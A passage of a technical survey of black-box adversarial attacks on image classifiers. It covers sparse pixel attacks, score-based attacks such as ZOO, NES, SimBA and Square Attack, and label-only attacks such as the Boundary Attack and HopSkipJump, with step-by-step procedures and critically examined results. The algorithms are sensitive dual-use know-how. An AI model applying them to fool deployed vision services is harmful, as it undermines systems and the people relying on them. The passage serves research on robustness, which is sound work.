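In the attack stage, the finished program runs on new pictures. It submits one candidate at a time until the label changes or the candidates run out. Its conditions determine which candidate comes next.

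Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested OPPSLA on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. It matched or beat the success rates of earlier single-pixel attacks, often with an order of magnitude fewer queries. They meant it for attackers who can make only a few thousand queries, too few for a full run of the original DE attack. An extended version changes several pixels and tries to change as few as possible.

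The learning stage also uses queries, because every trial program has to run against a classifier. An attacker with thousands of pictures can spread these queries across them, but one with a single picture may save no queries overall. The programs also worked on classifiers other than the one used for learning, so an attacker could learn on their own model and query the target only during the attack itself.

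### Random search over sets of pixels

Sparse-RS (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is simpler than any of these methods and became the standard for comparison. The attacker chooses the number of pixels, *k*, in advance. Each changed pixel gets one of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or the maximum: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow.

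1. Pick *k* pixels at random and give each one of the eight colours at random.
2. Submit the picture and record the margin.
3. Replace some of the *k* pixels with others, again with random colours.
4. Submit the new picture. Keep the replacements if the margin fell, and undo them otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, replacing fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

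Unlike in the random search that Su and colleagues compared with DE, every guess here starts from the best set so far.

Croce and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with up to 10,000 queries for each of 500 pictures. Changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a picture, raised the error rates to 98.2% on VGG-16 and 95.8% on ResNet-50. These rates include pictures that the networks already misclassified. If those were a quarter of the total, the attack succeeded on 97.6% and 94.4% of the rest. With 150 pixels, the attack fooled VGG-16 on every picture it had classified correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

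Sparse-RS beat white-box attacks, which can read the gradient. The best of these in the 50-pixel comparison, PGD₀, reached error rates of 87.0% and 81.2%. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change to a pixel, but here the attacker makes large changes to a few pixels and has to choose which ones. The comparison shows that a failed white-box attack is poor evidence that a network can resist changes to a few pixels.

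Croce and colleagues explain the low query counts with a proof for a simplified case, a linear model with *d* inputs that are each 0 or 1. Finding the best *k* inputs to change would take about *d* queries, one for each input. But an attacker may not need the best ones. If any *k* of the *m* best will do, and the search replaces one input at a time, the expected number of queries is less than

(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

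With 50,176 inputs, one for each pixel in a 224 × 224 picture, and 50 changes chosen from the best tenth, the formula gives about 3,000. Neural networks aren't linear, so the formula can't predict how many queries a real attack will need, but it shows why a search can succeed without testing every pixel.

The attack also works better when the altered pixels can be spread across the picture. When Croce and colleagues confined the change to a single 20 × 20 square, the attack succeeded on only 87.8% of pictures on VGG-16 and 79.5% on ResNet-50, even though it could alter 400 pixels instead of 50 and had the same limit of 10,000 queries.

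### Remembering which pixels matter

Sparse-RS keeps only its current best set. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) also keeps information from earlier attempts. The attack first makes a second picture by giving each pixel one of the same eight colours at random. Since this fixes the colours, it then only has to choose which pixels to copy from that picture into the original.

For each pixel, the attack tracks how often it has been in the set and how often removing it made the result worse. A pixel whose removal often worsened the result probably influences the network strongly, so the attack tends to keep it and replace others. When choosing new pixels, it favours those whose random colour differs most from the original, since turning a nearly black pixel black would achieve little. As in Sparse-RS, the attack replaces fewer pixels over time.

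Vo and colleagues report that BruSLeAttack needs fewer queries than Sparse-RS on several datasets and networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries. They also tested it on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides a picture into square patches and learns how they relate. In one example, the attack changed 80 pixels to make ResNet-50 label a minibus as a warplane and 220 to make the transformer do the same, but one picture isn't enough to conclude that transformers are generally more robust.

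None of these random searches limits how much a pixel's colour can change, so the altered pixels are often easy to see. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (Williams, 2023) addresses this problem, which the five-pixel attack had also tried to solve. It uses an evolutionary search to reduce both the number of altered pixels and the size of each change, and ranks these two goals by priority, whereas the five-pixel attack gave them fixed weights.

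### Strokes and vision transformers

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence on transformers. Its attack draws thin coloured rectangles, or strokes, on the picture, typically 24 pixels long and one or two wide. In each round it submits 25 random strokes and keeps the best one. Once the strokes cover a chosen share of the picture, the attack instead removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 replacements, and keeps any that improve the result.

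The main tests used 500 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per network, with a limit of 10,000 queries. When changing a nominal 1% of the picture, or about 500 pixels, STROKE succeeded on 92.8% of pictures on ResNet-50 and 95.8% on the transformer ViT-B/16. At 2%, the rates were 98.4% and 95.2%. On two other transformers, also at 2%, it succeeded on 98.4% of pictures for Swin-B, with an average of 780 queries, and 99.8% for DeiT-B, with an average of 592. These results show no sign that transformers resist such changes better than convolutional networks.

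Gupta and colleagues also reran the square-patch version of Sparse-RS. At 2%, it fooled ViT-B/16 on 94.28% of pictures, using 2,915 queries on average, and ResNet-50 on 92.43%, using 1,557. Transformers may therefore take more queries to fool in some attacks without being safer in the end.

STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage over all the attacked pictures reaches 1% or 2%. Pictures that are easy to attack need only a few strokes and keep the average down, so the attack can cover much more than that percentage of the difficult ones. On VGG-16 at 2%, for example, the average was 176 queries per picture, or about seven strokes and at most 0.7% of the picture. The 100% success rate on that network therefore doesn't show that changing at most 2% of each picture was always enough.

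In a small physical test, Gupta and colleagues photographed the altered pictures with a phone from 20 centimetres away. The success rate dropped from 99% to 46%. Many of the changes evidently worked only when the network received the exact pixel values.

### How many pixels it takes on accurate models

The table collects untargeted results on ImageNet. The attacks had different query limits and pictures, so small differences between rows mean little.

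| Attack | Network | Pixels changed | Success | Average queries | Query limit | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE with penalty, F = 0.1 | AlexNet | 5 | 31.87% | About 40,000 | 40,000 | 250 |
| DE from Torchattacks | ResNet-18 | 25 | 13% | 11,032* | 15,000 | 83 correct |
| Simulated annealing, StrAttack start | ResNet-18 | 25 | 84–87% | 3,598* | 15,000 | 83 correct |
| Sparse-RS | ResNet-50 | 50 | 95.8%† | Not given | 10,000 | 500 |
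| Sparse-RS | VGG-16 | 150 | 100% | 171 | 10,000 | Correct ones among 500 |
| STROKE | ResNet-50 | About 1,000‡ | 98.4% | 796 | 10,000 | 500 correct |
| STROKE | ViT-B/16 | About 500‡ | 95.8% | 1,106 | 10,000 | 500 correct |

\* The average covers all 100 pictures, including those already misclassified.
† The error rate is measured after the attack and includes pictures already misclassified.
‡ The figure is nominal, and individual pictures can have more.

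Every high success rate in the table comes from changing at least 25 pixels. Changing one pixel fooled AlexNet on 16% of pictures, but AlexNet is far less accurate than the other networks here. OPPSLA's experiments included single-pixel attacks on ImageNet networks, so researchers are still studying them on large pictures. But the evidence that an attacker can fool an accurate ImageNet network on nearly any picture comes from changing 50 pixels or more.

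The pixel counts are allowances, though, not the smallest numbers that would work. Sparse-RS always changes all *k* pixels, even if three would have been enough, so its success with 50 pixels is weak evidence of how often one would be enough. The model's owner could test this directly for the eight colours, since a 224 × 224 picture has only 401,408 such single-pixel variants. Ruling out every possible colour would take a much larger search or a formal proof.

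### A review of 32 single-pixel studies

In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers have studied these attacks since 2017. They found 73 papers that looked relevant, but couldn't obtain 25 and rejected another 16, which left 32.

Most of the 32 studies used small or simple images, especially those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only four used what the reviewers considered highly diverse data. The reviewers rated 28 studies as reproducible but found complete code for only two. None of the 32 measured how well single-pixel attacks work on vision transformers. The results for STROKE don't show this either, because its strokes cover hundreds of pixels.

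Most of the studies reported a success rate, but few reported the number of queries or the running time, which readers need to judge whether an attack is practical. The review is inconsistent about which studies did, since one of its tables lists three and the text lists four others. Another table gives OPPSLA's success rate only as "High".

The review pools studies with very different designs. Some attack photographs, while others attack medical images or systems that detect eavesdropping on quantum communications. One uses single pixels to hide messages, and several test defences. Some attacks change more than one pixel or need partial access to the model. Morshed and colleagues warn that the success rates aren't comparable and can't be used to rank search methods.

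They are less cautious in their map of vulnerable applications, where they rate ordinary photographs as low to moderate risk. They say this is partly because transformers and other large networks spread their attention over the whole picture, but they had found no single-pixel experiments on transformers that could support this explanation.

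## Experiments with attacks that read probabilities

The attacks in the last two sections make large changes to a limited number of pixels. An attacker can instead change every pixel slightly, and then has to decide whether to raise or lower each colour value. The attacker can use the class probabilities to estimate the gradient and follow it as a white-box attacker would, or to test changes directly and keep the ones that help. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the goal of both methods as pushing the margin below zero before the queries run out.

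### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated each entry of the gradient by nudging one colour value up and then down:

(f(x + he_i) − f(x − he_i)) / 2h

Here x is the picture, e_i is a change to value i alone, h is a small step, and f is the score the attacker wants to lower. In the nine-pixel example from the first section, raising one pixel by 0.01 might give a margin of 0.451, and lowering it by 0.01 a margin of 0.439. The difference is 0.012 over a distance of 0.02, so the slope is 0.6.

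Estimating each slope takes two queries. That is manageable for nine pixels, but a 299 × 299 colour picture has 268,203 values, so one full estimate takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

ZOO therefore estimates the gradient for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, changes those values, and picks another 128. It also designs the change as a 32 × 32-pixel picture and enlarges it to full size, which cuts the number of values to 3,072. For difficult pictures, it moves on to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, and concentrates on the regions where the change is already largest.

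On 150 ImageNet pictures that Inception-v3 classified correctly, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9%, with changes averaging 1.20 in L2 size. A white-box attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 0.37. ZOO could estimate up to 192,000 slopes per picture, which takes 384,000 queries. In a much harder test, it made the network label a picture of a bagel, which the network had recognised with 97% confidence, as a "grand piano". This took about 3.9 million queries, and a run without the gradual enlargement failed.

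The method also depends on very fine control of the input. ZOO used an h of 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A service that accepts only such files would receive two identical pictures, so the estimated slope would be zero. The attacker would need a larger h, which makes the slopes less accurate.

### Random directions

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* nudges all the values at once, in random directions. It uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which, despite the name, is a way of estimating a gradient:

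(1/2nσ) Σ u_i [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)]

Each u_i is a picture of random noise, σ sets its strength, and n is the number of noise pictures. The attacker measures the slope of f along each u_i, multiplies u_i by that slope, and averages the results. In a targeted attack, f is the probability of the target class, so the attacker wants to increase f.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and the target's probability rises at a rate of 0.6 as the first pixel's value increases and 0.2 as the second's does. Testing the direction (1, −1) gives a slope of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the estimate is (0.4, −0.4). Its sign is wrong for the second pixel, but a small step along it still raises the probability because the first pixel has the larger effect. Testing (1, 1) gives a slope of 0.8 and an estimate of (0.8, 0.8). The two estimates average to (0.6, 0.2), the true gradient.

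Even an estimate from a single direction is useful, because multiplying the direction by its slope reverses it if it leads downhill. If σ is small enough, the average over several directions can't point downhill either.

Using more directions makes the estimate more accurate, but the attacker makes more progress per query with fewer. The experiments used 50 noisy pictures per estimate, or 25 pairs. In a space of 268,203 values, a step along such an estimate makes only about 1% as much progress as an equally long step along the true gradient (√(25/268,203) ≈ 0.01). But the estimate takes less than a ten-thousandth as many queries as a full estimate by ZOO's formula, so the attacker makes roughly a hundred times as much progress per query. This calculation assumes that the score changes almost linearly over each step.

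The attack targeted Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a random target class for each and an L∞ limit of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is 231 steps of 50 queries, and about 2% of the queries needed to estimate the full gradient once, one input value at a time.

### Using prior knowledge of the gradient

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested how accurate a gradient estimate needs to be, using a single step of the fast gradient sign method at an L∞ size of 0.05. The step used the correct sign for a random fifth of the values and a random sign for the rest. Over 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures were then misclassified, though this may include some that the network already got wrong. Half of the random signs are right by luck, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. The wrong signs cancel out most of the right ones,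 leaving about a fifth of the full effect, which was often enough to fool the network.

They also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They found two kinds of prior knowledge that help an attacker do better. First, the gradient changes little from one step to the next. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was typically about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so the attacker can estimate one slope for each square tile of pixels. With tiles six pixels wide, the number of unknown slopes falls from 268,203 to about 7,500.

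Their attack builds this knowledge into a method from bandit optimisation, the study of choices where one learns only the result of the option tried:

1. Keep a running guess *v* of the gradient, starting from zero.
2. Draw a random direction *u* and make two new guesses, one by adding a little of *u* to *v* and one by subtracting it.
3. Shift the picture slightly along each new guess and submit both results.
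4. Adjust *v* towards the guess that did more to mislead the model.
5. Move the picture a small step along *v* and return to step 2.

Each round needs only two queries because *v* carries over information from earlier rounds. The attacker also uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels by giving *v* and *u* one value for each colour in each tile.

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 ImageNet pictures and a limit of 10,000 queries for each.

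| Attack | Success, L∞ | Mean queries, L∞ | Success, L2 | Mean queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, similar steps | 88.4% | 1,781 | 69.6% | 2,690 |
| Bandit, similar steps and pixels | 95.4% | 1,117 | 84.5% | 1,858 |

The query averages cover only successful attacks. Under the L∞ limit, the attack in the middle row has a slightly higher average than NES only because it also fooled the network on harder pictures. On the pictures where NES succeeded, the middle-row attack needed an average of 1,214 queries, and the version with both kinds of prior knowledge needed 703, about 2.5 times fewer than NES.

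### SimBA: add a pattern or subtract it

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, did without a gradient estimate altogether. Their attack, SimBA, takes its changes from a fixed list of patterns:

1. Pick a pattern at random that the attack hasn't tried yet.
2. Add it to the picture at strength ε and submit the result. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
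3. Otherwise, subtract the pattern instead, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither helps, discard the pattern.
5. Repeat until the label changes.

In the basic version, each pattern is a single colour value of one pixel. In SimBA-DCT, the patterns are smooth waves of light and dark across the picture. The patterns in each list are orthogonal, so none of them undoes or repeats part of another. The L2 size after *T* accepted patterns is therefore ε√*T*, apart from clipping at the limits of brightness. The experiments used a strength ε of 0.2, so 100 accepted patterns give an L2 size of 2 and 400 give 4.

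A strength of 0.2 is a change of 51 brightness steps. The basic version therefore makes large changes to a few hundred values, much like the few-pixel attacks, while SimBA-DCT spreads its change over the whole picture. SimBA-DCT also wastes fewer queries. On ResNet-50, 98% of the waves lowered the probability of the correct class when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single values.

The main experiment attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. These are the untargeted results:

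| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |
| Bandit, similar steps and pixels | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
| SimBA | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |

The medians were lower than the means, at 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT, because a few difficult pictures raise the means. In targeted attacks, SimBA succeeded on every picture with a median of 7,038 queries. SimBA-DCT had a lower median, 4,854, but succeeded on only 96.5% of pictures, probably because some need finer changes than its waves allow. On the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10, the waves had no advantage.

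The comparison between SimBA and NES is probably unfair to NES. Guo and colleagues ran NES with its default settings, and it needed more queries for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones (28,174 and 20,614), although untargeted attacks are easier. The defaults came from a paper on targeted attacks with a limit on L∞ size, not L2 size. When Ilyas and colleagues tuned NES for untargeted L2 attacks, its successful attacks took 2,938 queries on average, though on a different network and with a cap of 10,000. The finding that SimBA needs about a third as many queries as the bandit attack is more believable, but Guo and colleagues ran the bandit attack with default settings too.

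### GenAttack: a small evolving population

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm. Like differential evolution, it keeps a population of candidates, but it makes new ones by mixing the values of two parents instead of adding scaled differences. The attack is targeted:

1. Make six copies of the picture and add different random noise to each, within the L∞ limit.
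2. Submit all six. Each one's fitness is the logarithm of the target's probability minus the logarithm of the other classes' total.
3. Stop if the fittest copy gets the target label. Otherwise, carry it over unchanged.
4. Choose two parents for each remaining place, favouring fitter copies.
5. Build a child by taking each colour value from one parent or the other.
6. Add random noise to some of the child's values, bring any that exceed the limit back within it, and return to step 2.

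(In step 5, the fitter parent should contribute more values. The printed formula divides one parent's fitness by the sum of both, which has the opposite effect when both are negative, as they are until the target has more than half of the probability.)

For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues designed the noise at a lower resolution and enlarged it, as ZOO does. They also made the mutations rarer and smaller when the search stopped improving.

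| Network | Pictures | L∞ limit | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 1,000 | 0.30 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 1,000 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| Inception-v3 | 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training | 100 | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |

Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training pictures. With this defence, the attack needed roughly twice as many queries but still succeeded almost as often. This training is meant to defend against examples transferred from surrogates, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would perform against networks trained to resist attacks on themselves.

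Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack needed 2,568 times fewer queries than ZOO on CIFAR-10, but GenAttack stops at its first success, while ZOO keeps searching for the smallest possible change. ZOO's published settings for CIFAR-10 allow nine runs of 1,000 rounds, or about 2.3 million queries. The median that Alzantot and colleagues give for ZOO, 2,064,798 queries, is close to that maximum, so it probably includes many queries made after the first success.

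GenAttack's results are closer to those of NES. Its median number of queries on Inception-v3 was 25% lower than the 14,737 that Alzantot and colleagues list for NES, but the NES paper reports a median of 11,550 on ten times as many pictures, which is almost the same as GenAttack's. Without the lower resolution and the adaptive mutations, GenAttack's median rose to 97,493, so it needs these two additions to be competitive on large pictures. A gradient estimator can also work at a lower resolution, as the bandit attack does.

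### Square Attack: random squares at full strength

The simplest search of all became one of the strongest. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search with no population and no gradient estimate. The L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift red, green and blue up or down at random by the full limit, ε.
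2. Pick a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, set the change across the whole square to either +ε or −ε.
3. Submit the result. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

With 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves eight times, after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 attempts, so the search moves from coarse changes to fine ones. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 × 224 picture, they are 50 pixels wide, and the last are 3 pixels wide.

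The attack uses only +ε and −ε because successful L∞ changes usually lie at these extremes. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, analyzed 1,000 adversarial examples made by a strong set of attacks and found that 70.43% of the changes were at one of the two extremes. Searching only these two values leaves far fewer possibilities to consider, but it misses the intermediate values that made up the other 30%.

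Squares suit the way convolutional networks process pictures. These networks slide small filters over the picture, and at each position a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. Take a 3 × 3 filter with nine equal weights of 1/9. If all nine values rise by ε, the output rises by ε. If each value goes up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically moves by only ε/3. A uniform square also moves the output in the same direction at every position inside it, so the next layer receives a consistent shift instead of noise. Filters that detect edges have weights that sum to zero, so they respond to the square's border rather than its interior. Real networks have many filters with mixed weights, so this explains why squares are a good guess but doesn't prove that they are the best shape.

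In the L2 version, a change in one place uses part of the allowance for the whole picture. The attack therefore picks two square windows, removes the change from one and uses the freed allowance to strengthen the change in the other.

On several ImageNet networks, Square Attack's untargeted L∞ version used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack. Mahmood and Rathbun note that it also failed less often than the bandit attack and other attacks on ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and VGG-16. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it read only the model's scores but succeeded about as often as projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps.

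### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still take these older attacks seriously. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls Square Attack very powerful and says that the best score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands.

But the number of queries needed depends heavily on how much each pixel may change. Many of the experiments above allowed an L∞ change of 0.05, or almost 13 brightness steps out of 255. Wang and colleagues allowed only 4 steps, with up to 20,000 queries, and attacks on a large ImageNet network became much harder.

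Their own attack, GreedyPixel, combines a surrogate with queries. It uses the surrogate's gradient to rank the pixels by importance. Starting with the most important, it tries all eight ways of shifting a pixel's red, green and blue values up or down by the full limit, and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin. Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with other attacks on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. Of the other attacks, MCG trains a separate network to generate the changes, while GFCS and SQBA also use both a surrogate and queries.

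| Attack | Target | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 745 |
| SQBA | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 17,418 |
| GreedyPixel | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1,997 |
| GFCS | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 42.2% | 12,217 |
| SQBA | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 21.6% | 15,538 |
| GreedyPixel | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.0% | 13,152 |

GreedyPixel needs 8,192 queries to try every pixel once on a CIFAR-10 picture, but 401,408 on a 224 × 224 picture. With 20,000 queries, it can try only 2,500 pixels of the larger picture, about 5%, which probably explains much of the drop from 100% to 60%. White-box attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of the same ImageNet pictures within the same limit. Nearly every picture therefore had an adversarial example, and the black-box attacks failed because they didn't find one before running out of queries.

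The comparison leaves out NES, SimBA and Square Attack, so it doesn't show whether GreedyPixel's surrogate and pixel-by-pixel search are better than random squares. Wang and colleagues also report high success rates on a vision transformer, ViT-Base, which agrees with the results for STROKE in the previous section. But the argument about filters applies less directly to transformers, which may be why the square-patch version of Sparse-RS needed more queries on one.

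Gradient estimates made from few queries can also fail when another process counteracts them. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) combines attacks with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in steps. In a simplified example, NES with eight queries per step fooled the target in only 10 of 100 runs. Weak estimates need many steps to add up, but each step of the diffusion model pulled the sample back towards its original class.

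### When each kind of search works best

Random search does well when many different changes would help. NES makes 50 queries before it moves the picture, whereas Square Attack can make progress with every query. The squares or smooth waves that random search tries are also much more likely to lower the margin than independent noise in every pixel. When useful changes are rarer, random search should lose some of this advantage. Guo and colleagues' results fit this: SimBA used 17 times fewer queries than NES in untargeted attacks but only 2.6 times fewer in targeted ones. Some of that difference comes from the unsuitable settings for untargeted NES.

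Evolution has a clearer advantage over gradient estimation when small changes to a picture don't affect the model's output. If a service rounds its probabilities to whole percentages, the tiny changes made by ZOO and NES will usually produce the same number twice. GenAttack compares pictures that differ much more, so it is more likely to detect a difference. But SimBA and Square Attack also make large changes, without needing a population. In a test on 20 pictures, Alzantot and colleagues found that larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total, so they settled on six. For slight changes to a whole picture, there is little evidence that a population as large as the original single-pixel attack's 400 candidates would justify the extra queries.

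Nearly all the main benchmarks give the attacker exact scores for every class and allow thousands of similar queries, so they can't show how these methods would rank against a deployed service. The order could change if the operator rounds the scores, adds noise to them or blocks repeated queries. Rounding and noise would hurt gradient estimators most, since they rely on the smallest differences between scores.

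## Experiments with attacks that read only the label

Every attack in the last section relied on differences between scores. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a service returns only the top label, the attacker's objective is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary.

### Why differential evolution stalls

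Differential evolution (DE) replaces a parent with its child only if the child scores better, so it can't make progress when all candidates score the same. When all 400 candidates in Su and colleagues' single-pixel search leave the label correct, the starting population doesn't change, and the search is little better than guessing. If a child does change the label, the attack has already succeeded, and ranking the candidates is no longer necessary.

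The five-pixel version would do even worse. Its score includes a penalty for visible changes, and if the network returned only labels, that penalty would be the only part of the score that differed between candidates. The search would then favour the smallest changes, which are the least likely to fool the network.

A simplified model in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) illustrates how much scores help an attacker. In this model, each helpful pixel that is changed lowers the margin by the same amount, and the label flips once enough of them are changed. Suppose an attacker changes 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, a tenth of all pixels are helpful, and the label flips when 20 of the 50 are helpful. A random set of 50 contains about five helpful pixels. An attacker who reads scores can swap one pixel at a time, keep every swap that lowers the margin, and reach 20 after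 about 200 queries. An attacker who reads only labels gets the same answer for 5 helpful pixels as for 19, and a random set has roughly a one in 40 million chance of containing 20.

The remedy is to start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and shrink the change. In the same model, the attacker could begin by changing all 50,176 pixels, then restore a random half of the changed ones with each query. After seven queries, about 392 changed pixels remain, about 39 of them helpful, and the label is still wrong. The attacker then restores the rest one by one, undoing any restoration that brings back the correct label. After about 400 queries in total, only 20 changed pixels remain, all of them helpful. Real pixels interact, so real attacks need more queries, but the starting point still matters because every label is informative close to the boundary, and the attacker can rank successful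 pictures by the size of the change, which takes no queries to measure.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues turned this idea into the first label-only attack that worked on ImageNet networks without a surrogate. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk:

1. Start from a picture with a wrong label. For an untargeted attack, draw every value at random between 0 and 255, and draw again if the model happens to give the noise the correct class. For a targeted attack, use any picture of the target class.
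2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance from the original the same, and submit the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and submit again.
4. Keep the new picture if its label is wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat until even tiny inward steps fail.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of the sideways steps from a point on it should keep the wrong label. If far fewer than half do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that length, so the attack shortens them. If about half or more do, it lengthens them. It also shortens the inward step if too many attempts fail and lengthens it if nearly all succeed.

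The sideways steps let the attack get closer to the original. Suppose a picture has two values, the original is at (0, 0), and the label is wrong wherever the first value is at least 1. The nearest adversarial example is then (1, 0). From (1, 1), the attack can't move straight towards the original without crossing the boundary. But a sideways step to (1.2, 0.75) keeps the distance at 1.41, and the attack can then move a sixth of the way to the original, reaching (1, 0.62) at a distance of 1.18. A sideways step in the other direction would restore the correct label, so the attack would reject it.

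Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three white-box attacks on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. One of the white-box attacks, DeepFool, repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps to the nearest point on it. The table gives the median squared L2 size of the change divided by the number of values in the picture, in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
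|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 250 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 58 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 75 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 56 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack found the smallest changes on CIFAR-10 and the second smallest on the other three networks. Squaring the lengths of the changes exaggerates the differences between attacks. Before squaring, the Boundary Attack's median change on ResNet-50 was only about 15% longer than DeepFool's. The Boundary Attack also beat the Carlini–Wagner attack on all four networks, but Brendel and colleagues ran that attack at its default settings, and better settings might have reversed the order.

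If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ResNet-50 figure corresponds to a typical change of 0.0003 per value, about a twelfth of one brightness step. An ordinary image file can't store changes that small, and rounding would probably remove most of them. The medians measure the distance to the boundary when a network accepts unrounded numbers, so a picture uploaded as an ordinary file would need a larger change.

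The gap to Carlini–Wagner was slightly wider for targeted attacks. On VGG-19, the median squared size of the changes was 99 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 57 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini–Wagner, so the changes were about a third longer. Both figures are much larger than the untargeted ones.

Because the attack sees only the label, it needs far more queries than attacks that use gradients. On ResNet-50, it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture over 20 pictures, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients, and Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 of each. At Google's former limit of 1,800 requests a minute, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours. Most of the queries go into the last refinements, though. In a targeted example, people could clearly recognise the altered picture as a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

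Ten runs on the same picture ended at essentially two different solutions, about equally far from the original, so the random start doesn't seem to affect the size of the final change much. Because the attack needs only a yes-or-no answer, it also runs on commercial services and on models with no gradient.

### HopSkipJump and the direction of the boundary

The Boundary Attack discards the result of a failed step. Chen and colleagues noticed that failed steps are also informative, because they show which directions lead back to the correct label. Their HopSkipJump attack uses both successful and failed steps to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary that leads most directly into the region of wrong labels.

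1. Start from a misclassified picture. For an untargeted attack, mix more and more noise into the original until the label changes. For a targeted one, take a picture of the target class.
2. Find the boundary by bisection. Submit the picture halfway between the original and the misclassified one, keep whichever half contains the change of label, and repeat.
3. From the boundary point x, try B random directions u of length 1. Submit x + δu for each, with a small δ, and record φ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
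4. Average the products φu to estimate the normal.
5. Step along the estimate, halving the step until the label is wrong. Return to step 2.

(One passage of the paper swaps the targeted and untargeted starting pictures, but the description of the experiments has them the right way round.)

The attack starts with 100 directions and increases that number in proportion to the square root of the round number. Bisection adds about 26 queries a round for a 224 × 224 picture because Chen and colleagues locate the boundary very precisely.

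Take a picture with two values and a true normal of (1, 0), and suppose the attacker draws four directions.

| Direction u | Label of x + δu | φ | φu |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | Wrong | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | Correct | −1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | Wrong | +1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | Correct | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Average | | | (0.7, 0.1) |

The average points within about 8 degrees of the true normal. The two directions that led back to the correct label contribute as much as the other two, because multiplying by −1 reverses them.

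Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the error. Let S be the margin with its sign reversed, so that S is zero on the boundary and its gradient ∇S lies along the normal. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance near x, then

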